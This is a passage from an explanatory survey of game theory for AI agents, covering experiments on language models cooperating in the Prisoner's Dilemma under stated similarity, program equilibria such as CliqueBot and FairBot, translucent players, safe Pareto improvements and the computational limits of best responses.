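| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

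When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating all reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity.

The condition predicts a sharp switch from defection to cooperation at 50% similarity. Gemini 3 Flash switched this way when Kundu and colleagues raised its reasoning effort to the highest setting. Changing the payoffs also had mostly the predicted effects. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 made no real difference, but making cooperation more valuable to the other player led Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma to cooperate almost always once similarity reached just 10% to 30%.

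The models' written reasoning shows that they interpreted the percentage in different ways. Qwen, at 40% similarity, assumed that the other agent would copy it with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. It calculated 0.8 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and derived a threshold of 50%. Claude Haiku, at 80%, calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which matches an 80% chance that both agents make the same choice. The threshold under that interpretation is 75%. The researchers had already rewritten the prompt several times because earlier versions led to incompatible readings.

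At 100% similarity, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini both gave answers based on the same reasoning: defecting is dominant and the two agents reason identically, so both will defect. This is the causal reasoner's answer, and the experiment cannot show that it is mistaken. But Claude Haiku's choices across the similarity levels are hard to defend on either causal or evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner would defect at every level, and an evidential reasoner who cooperates at 80% should also cooperate at 100%. A tester can therefore criticise Claude Haiku's choices without deciding which theory is right.

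If the models' written reasoning reflects how they chose, most of those that cooperated seem to have done so because they expected to gain from it, not out of kindness. Another language model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was common throughout, and the argument that similar agents will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent.

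The description works less well with a third player. When three agents decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, the similarity condition again puts the threshold at 50%. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time at any level of similarity, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or more.

### When the score means nothing

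Neither decision theory gives a player any reason to respond to a score that carries no information about the other's choice, but some of the models did respond to one. Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models and named the test on which the similarity score was supposedly based. The ten tests included questions about morality, personality and everyday interests, as well as two controls in which an outside process assigned each agent a random series of coin tosses or die rolls.

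Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as the score based on these random series rose, much as they did with other scores. GPT-5.4 mini defected as usual. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices. When the prompt gave the difference instead of the similarity ("20% different" rather than "80% similar"), Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was not available.

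Scores based on the models' real answers raise a different problem, because they depend on which questions are used. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models agreed on four sets of questions, then told the models the result and had them play each other. The models rarely agreed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and when given that score they defected almost every time, earning 1.02 on average. They agreed much more often on moral dilemmas, and earned an average of 1.73 when given that score.

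The researchers also let the models judge similarity for themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning. The models rated each other as highly similar even on Humanity's Last Exam, and average earnings rose to 1.62. They were more convinced of their similarity, although it had not increased. Such agents do well as long as the others are equally convinced, but anyone who can give them a false similarity score can earn 3 by defecting against them.

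*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared 276 pairs of language models across eight games and found more cooperation between models with more similar internal representations. But models can behave alike without reasoning about their similarity, so this result does not show whether the models followed anything like the similarity condition.

### Playing against the same model

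In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that their counterparts were running the same model, without giving any score. Separate copies then played one-shot games without communicating. The researchers scored the players' combined payoff so that 0 was the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 the best possible result and −1 the worst. With the payoffs used here, a score of 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would mean a payoff of 1.5 for each player.

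Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest models, beat the Nash score in nearly all the two-player games. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in most of the other games, scoring between 0.47 and 0.60. Most of the eleven smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that knowing about their shared identity helps players when they need to match. But they describe no runs in which the models lacked this information, so the scores do not show how much of the cooperation it caused. Some of the small models might have cooperated anyway, as GPT-4o often did in Kundu and colleagues' experiment when the prompt did not mention similarity.

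Similarity hurts players in games where they do best by choosing different actions. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in those games because the copies kept choosing the same action. The similarity condition for exact copies cannot guarantee the best result in these games, since it only compares cases in which both players use the same strategy. If two players get 1 each for differing and 0 for matching, the best shared strategy is to toss a coin, which gives each an average of 0.5. Those smaller models did worse than they would have by tossing a coin because they did not randomise enough.

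### Similarity learned from experience

In practice, agents may have to judge how similar they are from what they have seen the others do. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on large pretrained models consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan ahead optimally. They explain the result with their theory of embedded agents, in which an agent infers that its partner behaves as it does and so takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

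According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw either their full history with each other or a record of how both had played against the same other characters. Cooperation after a shared history is weaker evidence for the theory, since an agent might be repaying past cooperation. Similarity is a more natural explanation when the two have only played against others, because they have nothing to repay.

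Several of the same researchers found that stable cooperation between learning agents can also arise in a different way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen opponents with fixed rules, and had to work out from its opponent's moves what kind of opponent it was facing.

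These agents learned to adapt to their opponent during a game, so an opponent could extort them by steering them into cooperating more than it did. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training made both more cooperative. When the researchers instead told each agent at the start what kind of opponent it had, agents that knew they were facing another learner ended up defecting against each other. So cooperation between similar agents does not by itself show that they cooperate because they are similar.

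### Do more capable models favour evidential reasoning?

Researchers can also ask models directly which decision theory they favour. In 2025, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, some of which concern how to act towards an agent that reasons similarly. According to Kundu and colleagues, this work was the first to establish that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

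If the trend continues, and models act on the views they express, cooperation between similar agents may become more common. Whether the trend also supports evidential decision theory depends on its cause. Agreement among people who had each worked through the arguments independently would be some evidence for the theory. But language models learn from much the same writing, including the philosophical debate, and often through similar training methods, so their agreement may have a common cause unrelated to which theory is correct.

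## Do the standards hold when programs can read each other's code?

A similarity score gives an agent a single number about its opponent, but if the opponent is a program, the agent may be able to read its code. Changing one program's code can then cause the other to act differently, so cooperation doesn't have to depend on treating a correlation as a reason to act.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and then picks an action in the original game. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file to read, as John von Neumann pointed out in the 1940s. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

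### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program, later called CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

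In the earlier case of two copies that could not read each other, only an evidential reasoner had a reason to cooperate. When programs can read each other's code, a causal reasoner who expects the other player to submit CliqueBot should submit it too, since any other program would cause CliqueBot to defect.

Tennenholtz proved the much more general result that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could get from some combination of strategies, as long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to. So reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how the players share the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can hold the other down to 1, there is also an equilibrium in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, giving Row an average of 1 and Column 2.5.

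CliqueBot is also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that the two programs defect against each other if one player adds a comment to the code, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy the result, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating the other program and copying the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, which each program then copies. A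 program that always defects gets only 1 + 2ε on average against it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and otherwise defects. Peano Arithmetic is a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, and it can also express facts about programs. If it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

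It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Löb's theorem settles the question. It states that the system can prove any statement *S* for which it can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*".

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S*". If *L* is provable, the system can also prove that *L* is provable, and from these it can prove *S*. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if *L* is provable, *S* is provable too. Combined with "if *S* is provable, then *S*", this gives "if *L* is provable, then *S*", which is equivalent to *L*. The system has therefore proved *L*, so it can also prove that *L* is provable, and *S* follows.

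Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If *B* is provable, then *A* is true, because the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate.
2. If *A* is provable, then *B* is true, for the same reason.
3. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* and *B* are each provable, so by steps 1 and 2 both are true.
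4. Peano Arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The result depends on which action requires a proof. If two programs each cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other defects, both will defect, even though they sound more generous than FairBot. The same five steps show this, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

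Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. As described, it may search forever for a proof, but Critch showed that two copies with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, how high the limit must be is still an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have formalised games between such programs in the proof checker Lean.

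FairBot does not always choose a best response. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets 2, when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the program that always cooperates, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

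### What happens to dominance

Nothing in the original payoff table has changed. Whichever action the other program takes, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. But the players are now choosing programs, and their payoffs depend on how each pair of programs interacts. Row's payoffs from four of them are:

| Row submits | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot |
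|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Always defect" no longer dominates even "always cooperate", which does better against FairBot. Within this table, CliqueBot weakly dominates "always defect", since it does better against CliqueBot and equally well in the other three columns.

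That last result depends on which programs are on the list. Barasz and colleagues observe that a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with X and defects against every other program. Against that opponent, X gets at least 2 and every other program gets at most 1, so X is the only best response. Therefore, if players may submit any program, no program is even weakly dominated, and every program is a best response to some belief.

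Such opponents are contrived, and a player can reasonably give them very little probability, so the requirement to best-respond to one's actual belief still matters. Suppose Row is sure that Column has submitted either CliqueBot or "always defect", and gives CliqueBot a probability of *q*. Submitting CliqueBot has an expected payoff of 1 + *q*, compared with 1 for "always defect". If *q* is zero, Row may as well submit "always defect". Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, because no program earns more than 1 against either.

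### Did the standards survive?

On one reading, the standards held and only the description of the game was wrong. Reasoning by cases requires cases that don't depend on the player's choice. If the players submit their programs simultaneously, Row's choice of program can affect Column's action but not Column's program. The cases should therefore be Column's possible programs, and a player who submits CliqueBot expecting to meet CliqueBot has then chosen a best response.

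On the other reading, these agents are not playing the game in the original payoff table, so their cooperation shows nothing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Levine says that defecting is dominant in the one-shot game if the players are opaque to each other. Programs that read each other are not opaque, and they also need a guarantee that the code they read is the code that will run. The two suspects in separate cells have neither that transparency nor such a guarantee.

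A player should submit the same program under either reading. The first is right that nobody has to give up dominance, but it overstates the significance of this. Dominance was appealing partly because Row could apply it without knowing anything about Column. In the unrestricted program game, dominance rules out no programs, and the case for CliqueBot depends entirely on what Row believes about Column. The second reading is a useful warning that testers need to know whether an agent's choice could affect what its opponent did before they mark cooperation as a dominated choice.

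The choice to evaluate is the developer's choice of program, as it was with Gauthier's dispositions, because FairBot cannot reconsider. Once FairBot has proved that the other program will cooperate, defecting would seem to bring 3. But if its code allowed it to defect after finding the proof, the other program could not have proved that FairBot would cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why players who can see each other's intentions should expect those intentions to be carried out when ignoring them would bring a higher payoff. It says conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as intentions formed during a game.

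A language model that reads its opponent's code and only then decides what to do has not bound itself in this way, but it can write a program that does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that models can also read such programs fairly well. They removed the comments and descriptive class names from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For 88% of the strategies, o4-mini correctly judged whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player that always cooperates.

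### Players whose plans may leak

Players who cannot read each other's code may still reveal something about their choices. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Each firm's board decides in private, but the decision may leak, and the other firm may then change its plans. Players are *translucent* if they believe that changing their strategy might lead others to change theirs.

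Suppose Row and Column both plan to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row thinks that if it switched to defecting, the switch would leak with probability ε, and Column would then defect too. The calculation is the same as for two similar agents, with the chance of a leak replacing the similarity, so Row should cooperate if ε is at least 1/2. Unlike similarity, a leak would cause Column to change its action, so a causal reasoner can accept the argument.

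Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same choice by the other player. That comparison is unsuitable if switching strategies could change the other's choice. Halpern and Pass therefore call a strategy *s* *minimax dominated* if some other pure strategy *s′* has a worst possible payoff that is higher than the best possible payoff from *s*:

min over *t* of *u*(*s′*, *t*) > max over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

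In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst payoff from defecting is 1 and the best from cooperating is 2, so cooperating is not minimax dominated. A translucent player can justify cooperating by believing that the other player will make the same choice it does.

Far fewer strategies fail this test. In the Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, claiming 2 guarantees a payoff of 2, but every other claim could bring 5 or more, so the test eliminates nothing. It doesn't eliminate C in the earlier three-action game either, because C always yields 1, while A and B could each yield 0. The coin toss that strictly dominates C doesn't change this, because Halpern and Pass count only domination by pure strategies. A player could rationally choose C if it believed that the opponent would respond to a switch to either A or B with the action that gives the player 0.

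Halpern and Pass prove that repeatedly deleting minimax dominated strategies leaves exactly those that rational translucent players could choose, if they also believe that the others would stay rational after any switch. If players instead believe that a switch would leave the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the result is ordinary rationalizability, so the usual dominance standard is the special case for opaque players. A drawback of the weaker standard is that it allows a player to justify cooperation by an unfounded fear that the others would detect a switch.

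### Dominance as a design assumption

People who delegate decisions to agents can also use dominance to predict what the agents will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and can send either an army or only its leader:

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
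|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each armed option strictly dominates both unarmed ones. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission and cannot predict whether the commission will demand the desert. If both commissions demand it, there is a war.

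The parliaments can improve on this without predicting anything. They tell the commissions to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same strategic problem they had with armies, so they should make the same demands. But when there would have been a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other outcome is worth what it was before. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that is certain to leave no player worse off than the default.

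The argument needs two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never play strictly dominated strategies, and that removing such strategies from a game doesn't change how they play the rest. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

The guarantee fails without the first assumption. If Bobbesia's commission might have gone unarmed anyway, Aliceland could have got 5 by default, but it gets at most 2 under the agreement. Even if both commissions would always have gone armed, removing the unarmed options might have changed which of them made a demand. A country that would have got 2 by default could then end up with 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, instructing both agents to cooperate is a safe improvement only if both would otherwise have defected. If only one would have cooperated, the other agent's player gets 2 instead of 3.

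A strategy that no agent would choose can still be useful to the people writing the agreement, as the unarmed options are here. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that also involves payments. In a version of Chicken, the first player dares and the second swerves, with payoffs of 5 and 1. The second player could also concede, which is strictly dominated and would make the payoffs 8 and 0. If they agree to use that outcome instead, and the first player pays the second 3, they end up with 5 and 3.

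Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that their first assumption becomes implausible if the agents can make credible commitments, delegate to further agents or play repeatedly. Agents that read each other's code may well be able to make such commitments. But the parliaments need a similar ability. Each tells its commission to follow the new rules only if the other parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to make an armed demand, much as CliqueBot cooperates only with a copy of itself. The scheme therefore works best when the people delegating can make their instructions depend on each other's but their agents cannot make further commitments. Developers who delegate to software agents would have to keep this ability for themselves and prevent their agents from making such commitments.

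## Can a program always work out a best response?

In a one-shot game with a small payoff table, a program can find a best response to a stated belief by calculating each strategy's expected payoff and picking the strategy with the highest. It can also check for strict dominance quickly. Repeated games are much harder, and against some opponents no program can find a best response, even when given the opponent's exact strategy.

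### How hard is it to check for dominance?

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) show in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* that a computer can check whether any mixture dominates a strategy by solving a single linear program, even though there are infinitely many mixtures. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve one in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

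In the earlier three-action game, A yields 3 or 0, B yields 0 or 3, and C yields 1 in both cases. The method needs positive payoffs, so we first add 1 to all of them, which changes no comparison. Let *a* and *b* be the weights on A and B. The linear program is:

- Minimize *a* + *b*
- subject to 4*a* + *b* ≥ 2 (matching C against the opponent's first action),
- *a* + 4*b* ≥ 2 (matching C against the second),
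- and *a*, *b* ≥ 0.

The minimum is 4/5, with *a* and *b* both 2/5. These weights match C's payoff in both columns and leave 1/5 of the probability unassigned. Since every payoff is now positive, assigning the remainder to A or B gives a mixture that beats C in both columns, so C is strictly dominated. Splitting the remainder equally gives the coin toss between A and B. If C yielded 2 instead of 1, the right-hand sides would be 3 and the minimum would be 6/5. No mixture of A and B could then dominate C, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

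Other questions about dominance are NP-complete. A proposed answer to such a problem is easy to check, but no polynomial-time method for finding one exists unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Conitzer and Sandholm's main results are:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does some mixture dominate this strategy? | Polynomial |
| Does iterated strict dominance eliminate it? | Polynomial |
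| Can iterated weak dominance eliminate it, in some order? | NP-complete |
| Can iterated weak dominance leave one strategy per player, in some order? | NP-complete |
| Does a mixture of at most *k* pure strategies dominate it, where *k* is part of the question? | NP-complete |

Iterated strict dominance is easy to compute because the order of deletion doesn't affect the result, so a program can delete strategies as it finds them. With weak dominance, the program may have to search through the possible orders. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The game has two strategies for each true-or-false variable in the puzzle, and deleting either one prevents the other from being deleted. The order of deletion therefore determines which variables are true, and the last strategy can be deleted only if those values solve the puzzle.

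"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which can be enormous. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated three times, a full strategy specifies an action after each of 21 possible histories, so each player has more than two million pure strategies. Researchers therefore usually describe players of repeated games by the programs they run.

### Opponents with a fixed number of states

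A finite automaton is a simple program with a fixed number of internal states. One example is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

A player can find a best response to a known automaton in an infinitely repeated game by looking for the cycle of states with the highest average payoff. Against tit for tat, always cooperating yields 2 per round, alternating between defecting and cooperating yields 1.5, and always defecting yields 1 in the long run. Cooperating is therefore a best response, although defecting strictly dominates it in the one-shot game.

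Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that finding a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is hard otherwise. Each extra opponent multiplies the combinations of states to consider, so ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, considered a player who is unsure which automaton a single opponent is using. Even checking whether a given reply is a best response is then also hard, unless the number of automata the opponent might be using has a limit known in advance.

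A player who has to discover the automaton by playing against it may also need an impractical number of rounds. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the player makes a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates as long as the player defects. An automaton with 31 states can have a combination 30 moves long, and for any search method, some combination will take more than a billion rounds to find.

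Learning algorithms are also hard to exploit, even for a player who knows exactly how they learn. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) gave the first proof that planning against a known learner can be computationally hard, but the proof covered only the problem of distinguishing a perfect score from a score one point lower. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) extended this to a standard algorithm that gradually gives more weight to actions that have done well. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time player can always come close to the best possible result against this algorithm, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

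Planning is easier in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The best plan against an idealized learner that adjusts continuously is to repeat one fixed mixed strategy, which is easy to compute. But *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) proves that computing the best plan becomes NP-hard in a class of games only slightly broader than zero-sum games.

### An opponent with no computable best response

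A program could solve all of these problems with enough time, but more time does not always help. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves that in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated forever, an ordinary program can play a strategy that has a best response, but none that a program can carry out. The argument below is based on the version in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020), where a player's payoff is its average over the long run.

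1. **Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and imagine running each with its own number as input.** Some stop and output 0, some stop and output something else, and the rest run forever.
2. **No program can sort the first group from the second.** Suppose a program called Sorter always answered either "zero" or "other", and was right about every program that stops. We could then write a program called Contrary that outputs 1 when Sorter answers "zero" about its input, and 0 when Sorter answers "other". Contrary has a number too. Given that number, it stops with an output that makes Sorter's answer wrong, so Sorter cannot exist.
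3. **The opponent uses rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests.** The test for program *n* is in round 2ⁿ. To pass, the player must cooperate if program *n* outputs 0 and defect if it outputs something else. If the program never stops, either move passes. The opponent doesn't know the right answers in advance, but runs the programs in the background for a few more steps each round. It cooperates until it discovers that the player has failed a test, and then defects forever.
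4. **A best response exists.** It passes every test and defects in all the other rounds. The opponent then always cooperates, so the player gets 3 in each of those other rounds. The tests become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average, which is also 3, the highest possible.
5. **No program can play that way.** If one did, we could run it against the opponent and use its move in round 2ⁿ to sort program *n*, which step 2 showed to be impossible. So every program eventually fails a test, the opponent eventually finds out, and the program's average is at most 1.

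A player can't recover from a single mistake in this example, but the result doesn't depend on that. Fortnow and Whang constructed a polynomial-time opponent that defects only for limited periods, so a player can always recover from past mistakes. With the payoffs used here, the best reply to it still averages 3, while no program averages more than 2.

The result holds only if the game goes on forever and the opponent can reward and punish the player. With a fixed number of rounds, a player could in principle check every sequence of moves. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that an opponent of this kind exists exactly when the player's highest payoff in the table is unavailable against at least one of the opponent's actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, because a player can get 3 against a cooperator but at most 1 against a defector. In matching pennies, which does not meet it, a player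 who can simulate the opponent's program can win every round.

*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) extended the result to players who value later rounds less than earlier ones. But if the discount rate is fixed, rounds beyond some point are worth almost nothing, so a program that plans far enough ahead can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff, even though it can't work out an exact best response.

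One theoretical way around the problem is to give the players more than ordinary computing power. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), every player can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Players with this device can play best responses to one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that a program can approximate some of these oracles by repeatedly revising its answers. But all the players must use the same oracle, which is hard to justify, according to the paper.

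### Charging for computation

A more practical response is to include computation in the payoffs, as Halpern and Pass (2014) do in *Algorithmic Rationality*. Each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the resources the program uses as well as on the outcome. In their example, a player is shown a large odd number and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. In Halpern and Pass's model, the best response is to decline if the computation lowers the payoff by more than the extra $1 raises it.

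This approach can also explain some cooperation. Suppose two players use tit for tat in a long Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. With the payoffs used here, the most either could gain by switching strategies is 1, by defecting only in the last round. But that requires counting the rounds, which tit for tat doesn't. If the memory needed to count lowers each player's payoff by more than 1, both are already choosing best responses. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation on people by showing them how many rounds are left. If they then behave differently, keeping count was probably a burden for them.

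However, a game may have no equilibrium if players' payoffs are reduced for the computation they use. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose a player loses 1 from its payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomizes.

- **Neither player can randomize in equilibrium.** A mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its parts, so at least one of the three fixed moves does as well as the mixture before costs. Switching to that move saves 1.
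- **The players can't both use fixed moves either.** At least one of them isn't winning, and that player could switch to the move that beats the other's.

The same argument works if the penalty for randomizing is only slightly larger than the penalty for making a fixed move. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists relied on players being able to randomize freely. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomizing carries no penalty and some further technical conditions hold.

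They also acknowledge two limitations. First, the model reduces a player's payoff for the computation used to run a program, but not for the computation used to find the best one, so the original problem recurs one level up, in the choice of program, as it did with Simon's satisficing. Second, a suitable choice of deductions can make any computable strategy look optimal. A tester can measure a program's running time and memory use, but still needs an independent way to decide how much to deduct for them.

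### Learning which estimates to trust

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects to theories that use ordinary probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, citing earlier work by Halpern and Pass as an example. The laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have the same probability, but recognizing that two statements are equivalent can itself take a lot of computation.

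Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the requirement to find the best option in each decision. Instead, they set a standard for how an agent learns over an endless series of decisions. At each step *t*, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward as *e*(*t*), and then receives a reward *r*(*t*). It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward *h*(*t*). For example, the set might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time. The agent must meet two conditions:

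- **It does not overestimate.** In the long run, the average of *e*(*t*) − *r*(*t*) is not above zero.
- **It gives every hypothesis a fair trial.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the results have been bad enough. Specifically, the sum of *r*(*t*) − *h*(*t*) over the tests must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

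Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known sum *x* and a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. But if the agent can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 will do better than promised, since the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Nor can the agent keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises 0.499, or one that recommends the known sum and promises exactly *x*. In the long run, its estimates must therefore be at least the larger of *x* and 1/2. Since it isn't allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much, so it must almost always bet when *x* is below 1/2 and take the known sum when *x* is above 1/2.

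Unlike an exact best response, this standard is always achievable. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets it by having the hypotheses bid against each other. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance, so they can eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

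In games, the standard permits much more than best response does. Two such agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than the highest payoff it could guarantee itself with a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 1, so the agents can end up cooperating almost all the time, even though each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round.

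This can happen because the agents judge defecting by the results of trying it. Suppose both usually cooperate and expect 2. Each agent has to keep testing a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises slightly more than 2, and cooperation lasts only if the hypothesis keeps failing those tests. If the other agent cooperates in a share *q* of the test rounds, defecting yields 1 + 2*q* on average, so *q* can't be much above 1/2. The agents must therefore tend to try defecting in the same rounds. If their tests were unrelated, defecting would yield nearly 3, and they would have to stop cooperating.

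Oesterheld and colleagues note that these agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, and learn to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist will therefore object that the standard allows an agent to keep choosing a strictly dominated strategy. The standard is also hard to use as a test because both its conditions concern the long run. An agent with any finite record of choices, however bad, could still meet them eventually.

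### Can a standard be right if nobody can meet it?

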